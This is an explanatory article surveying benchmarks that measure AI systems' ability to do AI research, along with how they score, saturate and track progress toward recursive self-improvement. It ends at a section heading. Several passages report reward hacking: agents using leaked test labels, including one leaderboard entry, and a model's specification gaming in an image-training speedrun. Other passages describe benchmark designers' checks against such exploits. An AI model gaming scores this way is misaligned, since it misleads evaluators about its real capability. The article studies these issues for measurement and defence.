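# Benchmarks for AI-assisted AI research and their use in tracking capability progress

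## What these benchmarks try to measure

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering needed to build better AI systems, from choosing ideas to running training. It includes work on safety and security as well as on making models more capable. AI systems now do part of this work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure that AI generates half of all new code at Google. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a growing number of them test how much of AI R&D an AI system can do. Researchers read the scores alongside timed comparisons with human experts, company usage records, surveys, trials, and combined capability scores that they follow from one model to the next.

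Most of the interest in these benchmarks comes from the prospect of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve the process that builds their successors and each generation speeds up the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in introducing its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. It is hard to measure how close RSI is, first because "AI research" covers many different jobs.

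### What AI researchers do all day

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from industry, nonprofits and universities to describe their work. They described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Thinking up hypotheses was very important but seemed to take relatively little time. Coding and debugging took much more time, even for senior people who managed teams.

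Two years later, the research institute Epoch AI published a more detailed breakdown of AI research work, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The title refers to O\*NET, a database that divides about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET is too coarse for this purpose; one of its entries for computer scientists is roughly "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI instead lists more than sixty tasks in six phases. To illustrate all six, suppose a team wants to try sparse attention, which takes less computation than the standard operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another.

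- Decide: choose whether this idea deserves people and computing time ahead of others.
- Design: work out the experiment and write the engineering specification.
- Build: write the code that puts sparse attention into an existing model, and prepare the data.
- Run: watch the training run, catch problems as they appear, and restore the run to health.
- Analyse: compare the results with those of the ordinary model and look for patterns across runs.
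- Communicate: write a memo with the main findings for the people who will decide what comes next.

Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI might automate the halves at very different times. Its staff then rated each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). A 2 means AI gives meaningful help while a person mostly leads the work, and a 4 means AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective.

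The list is most useful for checking what a benchmark leaves out. Epoch AI warns of "streetlighting", which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. It is easier to test whether AI can fine-tune a small, old language model than whether it can coordinate five projects at once, across a million lines of code and with no clear criterion of success. Performance in one phase is also a poor guide to performance in another, so an average across phases can mislead. OpenAI has since used the taxonomy to sort its own researchers' agent activity. Its figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), show AI succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model.

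A list of what people do now can also become outdated. AI systems may not need to write memos to each other, and Epoch AI concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present-day research, in which case the list would not cover any of that progress.

### From a task to a score

Most of these benchmarks test agents, which are language models set up to act over many steps, for example by writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. The software that gives the model tools, memory and a time limit is called the harness. The same model can do better or worse in a different harness, so a score reflects the model and the harness together.

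An invented task shows how the scoring works. The agent receives a program that trains a model to recognise objects in photographs, and has eight hours to improve it. The program already works, and gets 70% of photographs right. This starting solution is the baseline. A human expert working on the same task reached 90%. When the agent's time is up, the benchmark's software measures the agent's version on a hidden test, a set of photographs that the agent never sees, since an agent that could see them might tune its program to those particular pictures. Say the result is 85%. The normalised score places that result between the two reference points:

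(85 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.75

A score of 0 means the agent did not improve on the baseline, 1 means it matched the expert, and anything above 1 means it did better than the expert. This rescaling lets designers average results from a task measured in percentage points with results from one measured in seconds. It also makes the score depend on how well the expert did. If a stronger expert had reached 95%, the same work would score 0.60.

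Scores can also mislead when an agent exploits how the scoring works instead of doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. For example, the agent might find a file containing the correct labels for the hidden test and write a program that copies them. Its score would rise sharply, but the image model would be no better at recognising photographs. Scores can also be inflated without the agent exploiting the scoring. If designers take tasks from public code repositories or competitions, the model behind the agent may have seen the solutions in training.

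Benchmarks can also saturate, meaning that the best systems all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. Chan and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which saturated all of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. METR's staff face a related difficulty with research skills. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

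### Three different quantities

Even a perfect score on a fair test would show only how well an AI does a research task alone. People often infer from this how much AI speeds up human researchers, and then infer from that how much faster AI itself is improving, but these are separate quantities that each need their own evidence.

Uplift is the change in human output or speed that comes from AI assistance. It can be smaller than a benchmark score suggests, because someone has to check the work. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent to test a method from a paper and being told that it failed. If the researcher has to redo the experiment to find out whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake, the agent has saved very little work. Uplift can also be larger than the score suggests. An agent that rarely finishes a whole task unaided may still write most of the code for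 it, and five of Owen's eight interviewees said they would rather have evaluations of partial automation than of tasks completed end to end. To measure uplift, experimenters have to compare people who have AI with people who don't. Chan and colleagues would add a group of AI systems working alone, to show whether the humans are still contributing anything.

Faster improvement in AI capability across a company or field is usually expressed as an acceleration factor, the current rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. A factor of 2 means that models now gain in six months what used to take a year. METR tried to estimate this factor in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous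 pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The factor alone doesn't identify the cause, since a company can also speed up by hiring or buying more chips. METR therefore made a second, more tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

### Why a high score need not mean fast progress

Owen showed the interviewees sample test tasks and asked what it would mean for their work if AI could do them. One said an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. Another estimated the time at "hours or days in a multi-month project" for the same task.

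Take the first answer, and suppose that AI makes that 60% of the work five times faster and leaves the other 40% as it was. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 40 + 60/5 = 52 days. The speed-up for the whole is

1 / (0.40 + 0.60/5) = 1.92

So making most of the work five times faster doesn't quite double the overall pace. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). The table gives the result for three shares, where 5% represents the sceptical interviewee's view.

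| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 50 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 60% | 1.92 | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 8.47 | 10.00 |

In the middle row, a further tenfold increase in the AI's speed raises the overall pace by only about a quarter. Going down a column helps much more. The list of tasks therefore matters a lot, because a benchmark can show enormous gains in one part of the job while the overall pace depends on parts it never tests. The 40 days of work that the AI doesn't speed up now make up 77% of the 52-day project. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own work, where the least automatable tasks will take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

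The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, and they may not. Checking the AI's output might add ten days to the project, which would cut the speed-up from 1.92 to 1.61. Researchers could also raise the speed-up by doing more of the tasks that AI has made quick, for instance by trying five versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to try.

Thomas Kwa of METR considered this question for code in a 2026 LessWrong post. If everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise a team's code output only up to a ceiling. A team that spends half its time coding could at most double its output, because even if coding were instant, people would have only twice as much time for the rest of the work. A company whose code output rises far beyond its ceiling has either found a way around the bottleneck or begun to write less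 valuable code. One commenter described something like the latter in product work, where the team could test more ideas for less money but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the modelling, so it remains unclear how much uplift a given rise in code output reflects.

Computing power, or compute, sets a second limit. Researchers test most ideas by training models, and the chips determine how long each training run takes. Suppose that half of a project's calendar time is spent on people's work and half on waiting for runs to finish. If people's work goes 1.92 times faster, the whole project goes only 1 / (0.50 + 0.50/1.92) = 1.32 times faster. However good the AI's research skills become, the project can't go more than 2 times faster if the runs still take as long.

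Whether the runs do stay the same is central to a long-running argument. If labour and compute are strong complements, meaning that neither is much use without more of the other, a shortage of compute soon limits what extra AI labour can do. If better thinking can substitute for compute, the limit is looser. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts. A team with that ability could skip many unproductive runs. Chan and colleagues expect compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work to dampen any acceleration, but still think some speed-up is plausible. Lorica reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

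### Inputs, process and outputs

The evidence comes from different stages between AI use and better models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to the September report of the same name, sorts its figures into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs are what goes into research, such as how heavily researchers use agents and where they spend their time. Process is the research work itself, including the tasks that people and agents complete. Outputs are what the research produces.

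OpenAI counts lines of code and numbers of experiments as outputs, alongside a capability index, which is a single number for each model estimated from many benchmarks. For measuring acceleration, it makes more sense to count only better models as outputs and to treat code and experiments as part of the process, because a team can double its experiments and end up with the same model. Inputs, such as the use of agents, are even easier to count but less informative, since heavy use is compatible with large gains, small gains or none. People care about better models, but these arrive after a delay and have many causes.

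Most of the chain is hard for outsiders to see. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September figures an "unusually granular picture" of automation inside a leading developer. METR got much deeper access at Anthropic, but Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. This gap matters because companies tie safety commitments to thresholds of acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. OpenAI argues that the law should require developers to publicly track their progress toward RSI. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive figures. Public benchmarks need neither arrangement, since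 anyone with access to a model and enough money for computing can run them.

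## Research tasks graded by a program

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI built the first widely used public benchmark from tasks that people had already attempted on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. In each contest, a company or laboratory posts a dataset and a question, and teams, sometimes more than a thousand, compete to make the best predictions.

### Kaggle medals

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) consists of 75 past Kaggle contests. The agent gets each contest's description and training data, trains a model, and submits a file of predictions. A program scores the predictions and looks up where that score would have placed on the contest's human leaderboard. Kaggle awards medals by rank, and in a contest with more than 1,000 teams the top 10% get at least a bronze. The main result is the percentage of contests in which the agent earns any medal.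 The best agent in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview model in a harness called AIDE, earned a medal in 16.9% of the contests.

That figure has since more than quadrupled. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% with the standard 24 hours per contest and 76.0% with 48 hours. One entry on the *MLE-Bench* leaderboard scores 77.8%, but its developers acknowledged that their agent used leaked test labels. Some of the leaks are very easy to use. In one contest, the agent has to predict whether someone asking strangers online for a free pizza will get one, and a data field naming the giver reveals the answer. The maintainers list four contests with leaks like this and have put off fixing them until a second version of the benchmark, because changing the tasks now would invalidate the scores already on the leaderboard.

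The medals are also an inexact comparison between agents and people. Kaggle keeps its test data private, so the maintainers made a new test set from the public training data, and agents are therefore scored on different data from the human contestants. Two of the contests date from 2013, when contestants didn't have the pretrained models that agents can now use.

Medals are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that an agent won no medal with a score of 0.99996 in a contest to spot cactuses in aerial photographs, where 150 teams share a perfect score. In the same experiments, one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% of attempts against 5.9%), but it beat fewer human entries on average and failed far more often to submit a valid entry. Run conditions also differ. *Praxist* (2026) compares agents only with others run on the same machines, and doesn't compare its results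 with the public leaderboard.

### Replicating papers

OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) uses published research instead of contests. Agents have to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference, without seeing the original code. A replication can be partly right in many ways, so OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to write a rubric for each paper. Together, the rubrics contain 8,316 small requirements. A language model checks each one separately, and the score is the weighted share of requirements that the agent met.

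Suppose writing the code counts for 50% of the score on a paper, running it for 20%, and matching the published results for 30%. An agent whose code is correct and runs but doesn't reproduce the results would score 70%.

The best agent in 2025 scored 21%, while machine-learning PhDs given 48 hours scored 41% on some of the papers. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.7% for a team of agents built on the open model GLM-5, and 29.5% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The scores for single papers behind the 33.7% run from 8% to 61%, so no paper was replicated fully and none scored zero.

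In August 2026 Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, published much higher PaperBench scores: 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max and 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores come from Code-Dev, a lighter version of the benchmark in which the judge reads the code but nobody has to run it or match the paper's results. The models were also newer and the judge was different, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase is progress. From the two sets of scores, I think writing plausible code for a paper is nearly solved, but getting the paper's results is probably still much harder.

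The choice of judge can greatly affect scores. *RECLAIM* (2026) cites a system for which the share of AI-written papers rated comparable to human ones rose from 13.64% to 81.82% when the judging model changed. Partial credit can also hide how rarely an agent completes a task. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends replication to 93 tasks, mostly in physics, chemistry, biology and robotics. Average partial credit reached 59%, but the best agent passed the threshold for a full reproduction, 90% of the rubric, on only 13 tasks. Careful grading is also expensive. Chen, Chen and colleagues spent about $832 on judging alone for one full PaperBench run.

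### RSI Bench

Researchers building a new model start from something that works and try to improve it, without the known answer that a replication has. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, built its newest benchmark, RSI Bench, around that situation. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), published on December 2, reports the first results. About 60 AI researchers contributed 45 tasks in 10 areas, including choosing training data, designing model architectures, making finished models run faster and building better evaluators.

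In every task, the agent receives instructions, code, data, a working baseline and a validation script that scores its work on practice data. It can edit, train and measure any number of times within a fixed budget of time and chips, at most 12 H100-hours (an H100-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100 chip). When the agent stops or the time runs out, the grading software copies only the submission into a clean environment and scores it on a hidden test. Each model makes three independent attempts at each task, and the headline figure averages them all. The 13 models made 1,755 attempts in total.

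The result is a normalised score with the best possible result, instead of an expert's, as the upper reference point. It gives the share of the gap between the baseline and that best result that the agent closes. In Yi and Gosai's example the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%. The best possible result is 100%, so the score is

(74 − 11) / (100 − 11) = 63 / 89 = 0.71

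or 71% of the gap. An agent that makes things worse gets a negative score, down to a floor of −100%. The floor matters most where the baseline is already good. If a baseline solves 90% of problems and the agent's version solves 70%, the formula gives −200%, and the floor halves the damage to the average. An invalid submission scores 0, so an agent that submits nothing usable does better than one that submits something slightly harmful.

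GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On tasks about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They blame the agents' behaviour as much as their skill, because agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts. They also note that scores are rising fast. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

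It would be a mistake to read 29.7% as "30% as good as a researcher". The top of the scale is a theoretical limit that may be unreachable, and nothing on the scale shows how far a person would get with the same 12 H100-hours. (RE-Bench, an older set of seven tasks, does have human attempts.)

The theoretical limit could matter a lot for pre-training. Researchers usually measure pre-training by loss, the model's error in predicting text, and Yi and Gosai give zero loss as an example of a best possible score. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. If an agent lowers a baseline's loss from 3.0 to 2.8, that might be a valuable discovery, but it closes only 6.7% of the gap to zero.

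Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, updated in October 2026, shows how much a percentage score can depend on the chosen limit. In one of its four tasks, agents have 24 H100-hours to improve a program that trains a small language model on Wikipedia text. The measure is bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. The starting program scores 1.370, and Claude Fable 5.2 reduced this to 0.823, better than the 0.85 that human researchers published in 2019 for a larger model under somewhat different conditions. Fable closed 40% of the gap between the starting score and the limit if the limit is zero, or 71% if it is 0.6, Vals AI's own estimate. The low pre-training scores on RSI Bench may still reflect a real weakness, since its baselines may be much harder to beat than this one, but the percentage alone isn't enough to tell.

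### Keeping out bad tasks and cheating agents

Scale received hundreds of proposals for RSI Bench. A task has to pass eight checks before it joins:

1. Reviewers look for room to improve, a realistic budget, and a clear statement of what must carry over from the practice data to the hidden test.
2. Automated checks confirm the file format, and a language model reviews the task against 43 criteria.
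3. A submission that changes nothing must come back as invalid.
4. Scale reruns the baseline to find its average score and how much that score varies by chance.
5. Agents try to break the grader instead of doing the task, and the designers fix any exploit that works.
6. Four leading agents attempt the task three times each under its real budget.
7. A language model reads the record of every attempt and looks for rule-breaking.
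8. Two Scale researchers confirm that the task is well specified, still hard for leading models, and able to separate weak models from strong ones.

If Scale uses the last check to reject tasks that leading models already do well, the average score will be low almost by construction. Rejecting them makes sense for a benchmark meant to last more than a few months, but it makes the 45 tasks an unrepresentative sample of AI researchers' daily work.

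Many of the other items on the list are there because of reward hacking. Designers also keep agents away from the grader's files. Chen, Peng and colleagues put even their practice grader on a separate server. The grading software for PAPERBENCHX deletes everything an agent's program has produced, reruns the program from scratch with the network off, and gives credit only for the new output. Vals AI retrains each submitted language model three times before scoring it. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026), a benchmark of 29 tasks, uses an agent to look for exploits in both the tasks and the finished attempts. Bespoke Labs says it has already used this agent to find problems in several widely used benchmarks.

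These measures work best against stolen answers and faked outputs, and help less when an agent improves the score in a way that the rules don't quite forbid. A LessWrong post, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a test in which models tried to cut the time needed to train a small image classifier from the record of 1.98 seconds. Anthropic's Fable reached 1.828 seconds with a legitimate trick using lower-resolution images, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found no improvement. But Fable also proposed changes that a later audit classed as gaming, and people had to do a lot of regrading by hand to separate these from the real gain, because an automatic score would not have distinguished them.

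### What counts as a big improvement

RSI Bench treats every percentage point as equally valuable. Meta's AIRS-Bench does not. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, took 20 tasks from 17 machine-learning papers, in areas such as question answering, forecasting and predicting the properties of molecules. Agents get 24 hours on one H200 chip and no starting code. The scale runs from the worst result any agent achieved, which scores 0, to the best published result, which scores 1. Before placing a result *s* on this scale, the benchmark transforms it:

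φ(*s*) = −log₁₀ |*s* − optimum|

The transform looks at how far the result still is from perfect, and goes up by 1 whenever that distance shrinks tenfold. An accuracy of 0.90 becomes 1, 0.99 becomes 2, and 0.999 becomes 3. The normalised score is then

(φ(*s*) − φ(worst)) / (φ(best published) − φ(worst))

For example, a task might have a worst result of 0.50, a best published result of 0.95 and an optimum of 1.0. The transformed values are 0.30 for the worst result and 1.30 for the best published result, so the denominator is exactly 1. An agent with an accuracy of 0.90 scores 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70, and an agent with an accuracy of 0.99 scores 2.00 − 0.30 = 1.70. On a linear scale from 0.50 to 1.0, the two agents would score 0.80 and 0.98.

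*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divides the improvement by the measure's full range, from worst to best possible, and counts any decline as 0. AutoResearchExam uses the same kind of logarithm as AIRS-Bench for measures with a known best value, but compresses the result so that it can never go above 1 and a strong reference solution scores 0.5. The table applies all four rules to one task, with both the baseline and the worst result at 0.50 and the reference at 0.95.

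| Accuracy | RSI Bench | FML-bench | AIRS-Bench | AutoResearchExam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1.70 | 0.63 |

The choice of scale can decide which agent ranks higher. If one agent reaches 0.90 on each of two such tasks, while another reaches 0.99 on one and stays at 0.50 on the other, the first leads by 0.80 to 0.49 on the linear scale, but the second leads by 0.85 to 0.70 on the AIRS-Bench scale. Compared with linear scoring, logarithmic scoring gives more credit for removing the last errors on a task and less for raising many tasks from bad to decent.

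There is a good case for the logarithm, since going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes nine errors in ten and is usually much harder than going from 0.50 to 0.59. But mislabelled test data and luck also have the most influence on the last few errors. The bottom of the AIRS-Bench scale also depends on which other agents were tested. If another agent had scored 0.20 in the example above, the agent at 0.90 would have moved from 0.70 to 0.75 on the scale, even though its own result had not changed.

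In the original AIRS-Bench results, the best of 14 agents averaged 0.402, and little more than half of all attempts produced a valid submission. Scores depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.161 with one try at each task and 0.402 when its harness let it keep improving its best program. Agents beat the best published result on four tasks. On one of these, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the winning agent trained two existing language models and combined their predictions, scoring 93.1% against a published 90.5%. This was competent engineering, but the published result wasn't very demanding to beat because it came from straightforward training of a single older model.

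Scores have risen since. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.684 for an agent built on a newer open model, Qwen3.6-27B. Adding a language model that picks the most promising of 15 candidate programs to run raised the average to 0.711. Letting that model run small pilot experiments before choosing raised it to 0.729. Together, the two versions set new records on two tasks, and each matched the original agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours. This is some evidence that judging ideas before running the experiment, which many people think of as research taste, can be automated, at least within a well-defined task.

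Zou and colleagues used FML-bench to test how much search strategy matters when the model stays the same. They ran six agents, all on GPT-5.4, through 18 tasks on subjects such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. Each agent could run 100 experiments per task, and the benchmark controlled the code editor and the test data. An elaborate agent that explores a branching tree of ideas averaged 0.193, while a simple one that keeps a change if it helps and otherwise discards it averaged 0.192. The simple agent did best where many small changes bring gains and stalled where most changes fail. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts simple and branches out once it gets stuck, and it beat all six.

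### Rankings depend on the time limit

Most benchmarks score the agent's final result, but AutoResearchExam also gives credit for reaching good results early. Each agent works for 24 hours without internet access and can submit as often as it likes. After every submission it sees its validation score, but never its hidden-test score. The final score is the average hidden-test score over the 24 hours, with each score weighted by how long it was the agent's current one.

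For example, suppose agent A reaches a score of 0.50 after one hour and never improves, while agent B reaches 0.30 after one hour and 0.60 after eight. Over 12 hours, A averages 0.46 and B averages 0.38. Over 24 hours, A averages 0.48 and B averages 0.49.

Real models showed a very similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra tended to start with a strong solution and had better hidden-test scores for about three hours, after which Claude Fable 5.1 did better. Because the average still counts Astra's early lead, Fable's average didn't pass Astra's until around hour 22, and then only narrowly. If Bespoke Labs had stopped at 12 hours, Astra would have ranked above Fable. Neither ranking is wrong, but a single time limit would have hidden that Astra did better early and Fable did better later.

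In long runs, validation scores can also mislead. An agent that tries fifty variants and keeps the one with the best validation score is partly choosing the luckiest. In one run, where Fable was speeding up a language model on ordinary processors, Bespoke Labs saw the hidden-test score fall after a submission that looked like progress on the validation data. Vals AI found a more serious case in a task where agents build software that helps a small model grade web apps the way people would. GPT-6 Astra picked a design that looked better in development, but on new apps its software agreed with human graders only 67.8% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.8-Max handled the problem better by resubmitting identical copies of its software to see how much the score varied by chance, then rejecting several changes that had seemed to help.

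More submissions didn't bring higher scores on AutoResearchExam. GPT-5.6 Sol only tuned the settings of an existing method in 55.5% of its sampled rounds, compared with 7% for Fable 5.1. Bespoke Labs also condensed the lessons of earlier runs into a one-sentence hint and tested it on 22 tasks. The hint raised Claude Opus 5's score in a short run from 0.441 to 0.547, while a full long run reached 0.592. The hint therefore produced about 70% of the gain from many more hours of work, although finding it was presumably the hard part.

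### Training one model with another

PostTrainBench is closer than most of these benchmarks to AI building AI. The agent receives four base models, which have only been pre-trained, and has to train them further to do well on five benchmarks. Chen, Peng and colleagues report that their agent, which runs mostly on the small, cheap model Gemini 3.5 Flash, performs about as well on PostTrainBench as Claude Opus 4.7 does in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. This suggests that a good harness can make up for a good deal of model quality.

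In Vals AI's version of the task, agents have 30 hours on sixteen chips to make an open model better at financial questions, starting from a score of 35.4%. Of 27 agents, 20 failed to improve on the original model, and many made it far worse. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 44.5%. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two versions, found that neither gave better answers, and submitted the original model with better instructions, which scored 40.0%. Vals AI counts that as good judgment, and it probably was, but it also means that a high score on a post-training task doesn't prove that an agent can post-train a model.

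### What a fixed metric leaves out

RECLAIM notes that in benchmarks that reward a high score, the designers fix the objective, the environment and the means of checking before the agent starts. The agent may still choose among many methods, and the preference models that Foster and colleagues built show that this choice can matter a lot. But someone else has already decided that the problem is worth solving, found a baseline, and established that there is room to improve. In Epoch AI's list of research phases, most of this work belongs under "decide" and "design". These early decisions matter because a researcher can do every later step perfectly and still have spent six months on the wrong question.

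Many research goals also come without a number to maximise. A team might want to know why a model behaves strangely, whether a safety test measures what it should, or whether an odd result deserves a follow-up. Such a proposal would fail RSI Bench's first check until someone found a way to score it. Designers can sometimes use human judgment as the metric, as in the web-app task, where even the two human graders who agreed most often disagreed on 6.4% of the items. But turning a vague goal into a sensible measure is a large part of research, and a person does it before the agent sees the task.

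The benchmark is also limited by its small scale. Twelve H100-hours is tiny next to the compute used to train a leading model, and some tricks that help small models stop helping when the model gets bigger. Researchers at AI companies spend much of their effort finding out which tricks still work in larger models, and a benchmark small enough to run 1,755 times can hardly test that. InnovationEval, which judges whole research projects against human work, gives agents more room to choose their own direction, but its scores are less clear-cut.

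## Tasks timed against human experts

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare people and agents on the same research-engineering tasks. It has seven open-ended environments, including one that involves making a program run faster on a graphics chip. METR recruited 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. About a quarter of those attempts matched or beat the designers' strong solution.

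METR then compared 2024 agents with human experts given the same total time. An agent could split its time into many short attempts and keep the best result. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. The agents made most of their progress early, while the experts kept improving with more time.

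Since then, humans have probably lost their lead on eight-hour tasks. METR included the seven environments in a larger set of tasks, mostly in software. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 50% on tasks in that set that take a person 12 hours. Faisal, citing The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

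### How METR measures a time horizon

A model from 2019 is hard to compare with one from 2025 on an ordinary benchmark, because newer models saturate any test easy enough for the older one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed placing all models on one scale, based on how long people take to do the tasks each model can do. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR calculates it in four steps.

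1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The 2025 paper used 170: 66 one-step questions that take a person seconds, 97 tasks from a suite called HCAST that take from a minute to about 30 hours, and the seven RE-Bench environments.
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and record how long they take.
3. Run the model on the same tasks and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve that predicts success from human time, and find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

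The shortest tasks are simple questions, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writing a program to do it takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing stock trades by a factor of 30. Software scores all the tasks.

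METR times professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years of relevant experience on average. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they work in the same computing environment as the agents and get the same instructions. They can search the web but can't use AI assistants, except on RE-Bench. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average would. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.

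METR runs each model six independent times on each task, and several people review any run that looks like reward hacking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements, estimates that the whole process takes one to two weeks or more per model. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, because a model that can do one can often do the others.

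The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 1/2 for any β.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, and news stories sometimes quote one figure and sometimes the other. Solving the formula for *t* gives

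t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

For 80% success, (1 − p)/p is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours if β = 1, but about one hour if β = 0.6. The table extends the calculation to higher success rates.

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 90% | 67 minutes | 15 minutes |
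| 99% | 6 minutes | 17 seconds |

The horizons differ this much because the time a task takes a human only roughly predicts how hard it is for an AI. A model can easily complete some 20-hour tasks but fails some 20-minute ones, so its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. If human time predicted difficulty perfectly, the model would complete every task up to some length, such as 10 hours, and fail every longer one, so its horizon would be 10 hours at any success rate. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86.

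The bottom row of the table also shows why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which many employers would care about more. A modest change in the slope cuts that horizon from six minutes to 17 seconds. METR adds that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A 50% success rate at a given task length can include tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. METR examined GPT-5, whose time horizon it then estimated at about two hours and 17 minutes, using tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kinds of tasks GPT-5 can do can rely on it for those tasks far more than the 50% suggests.

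The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take human experts, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing many short tasks in a row doesn't give a model a longer horizon, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### From seven months to less than four

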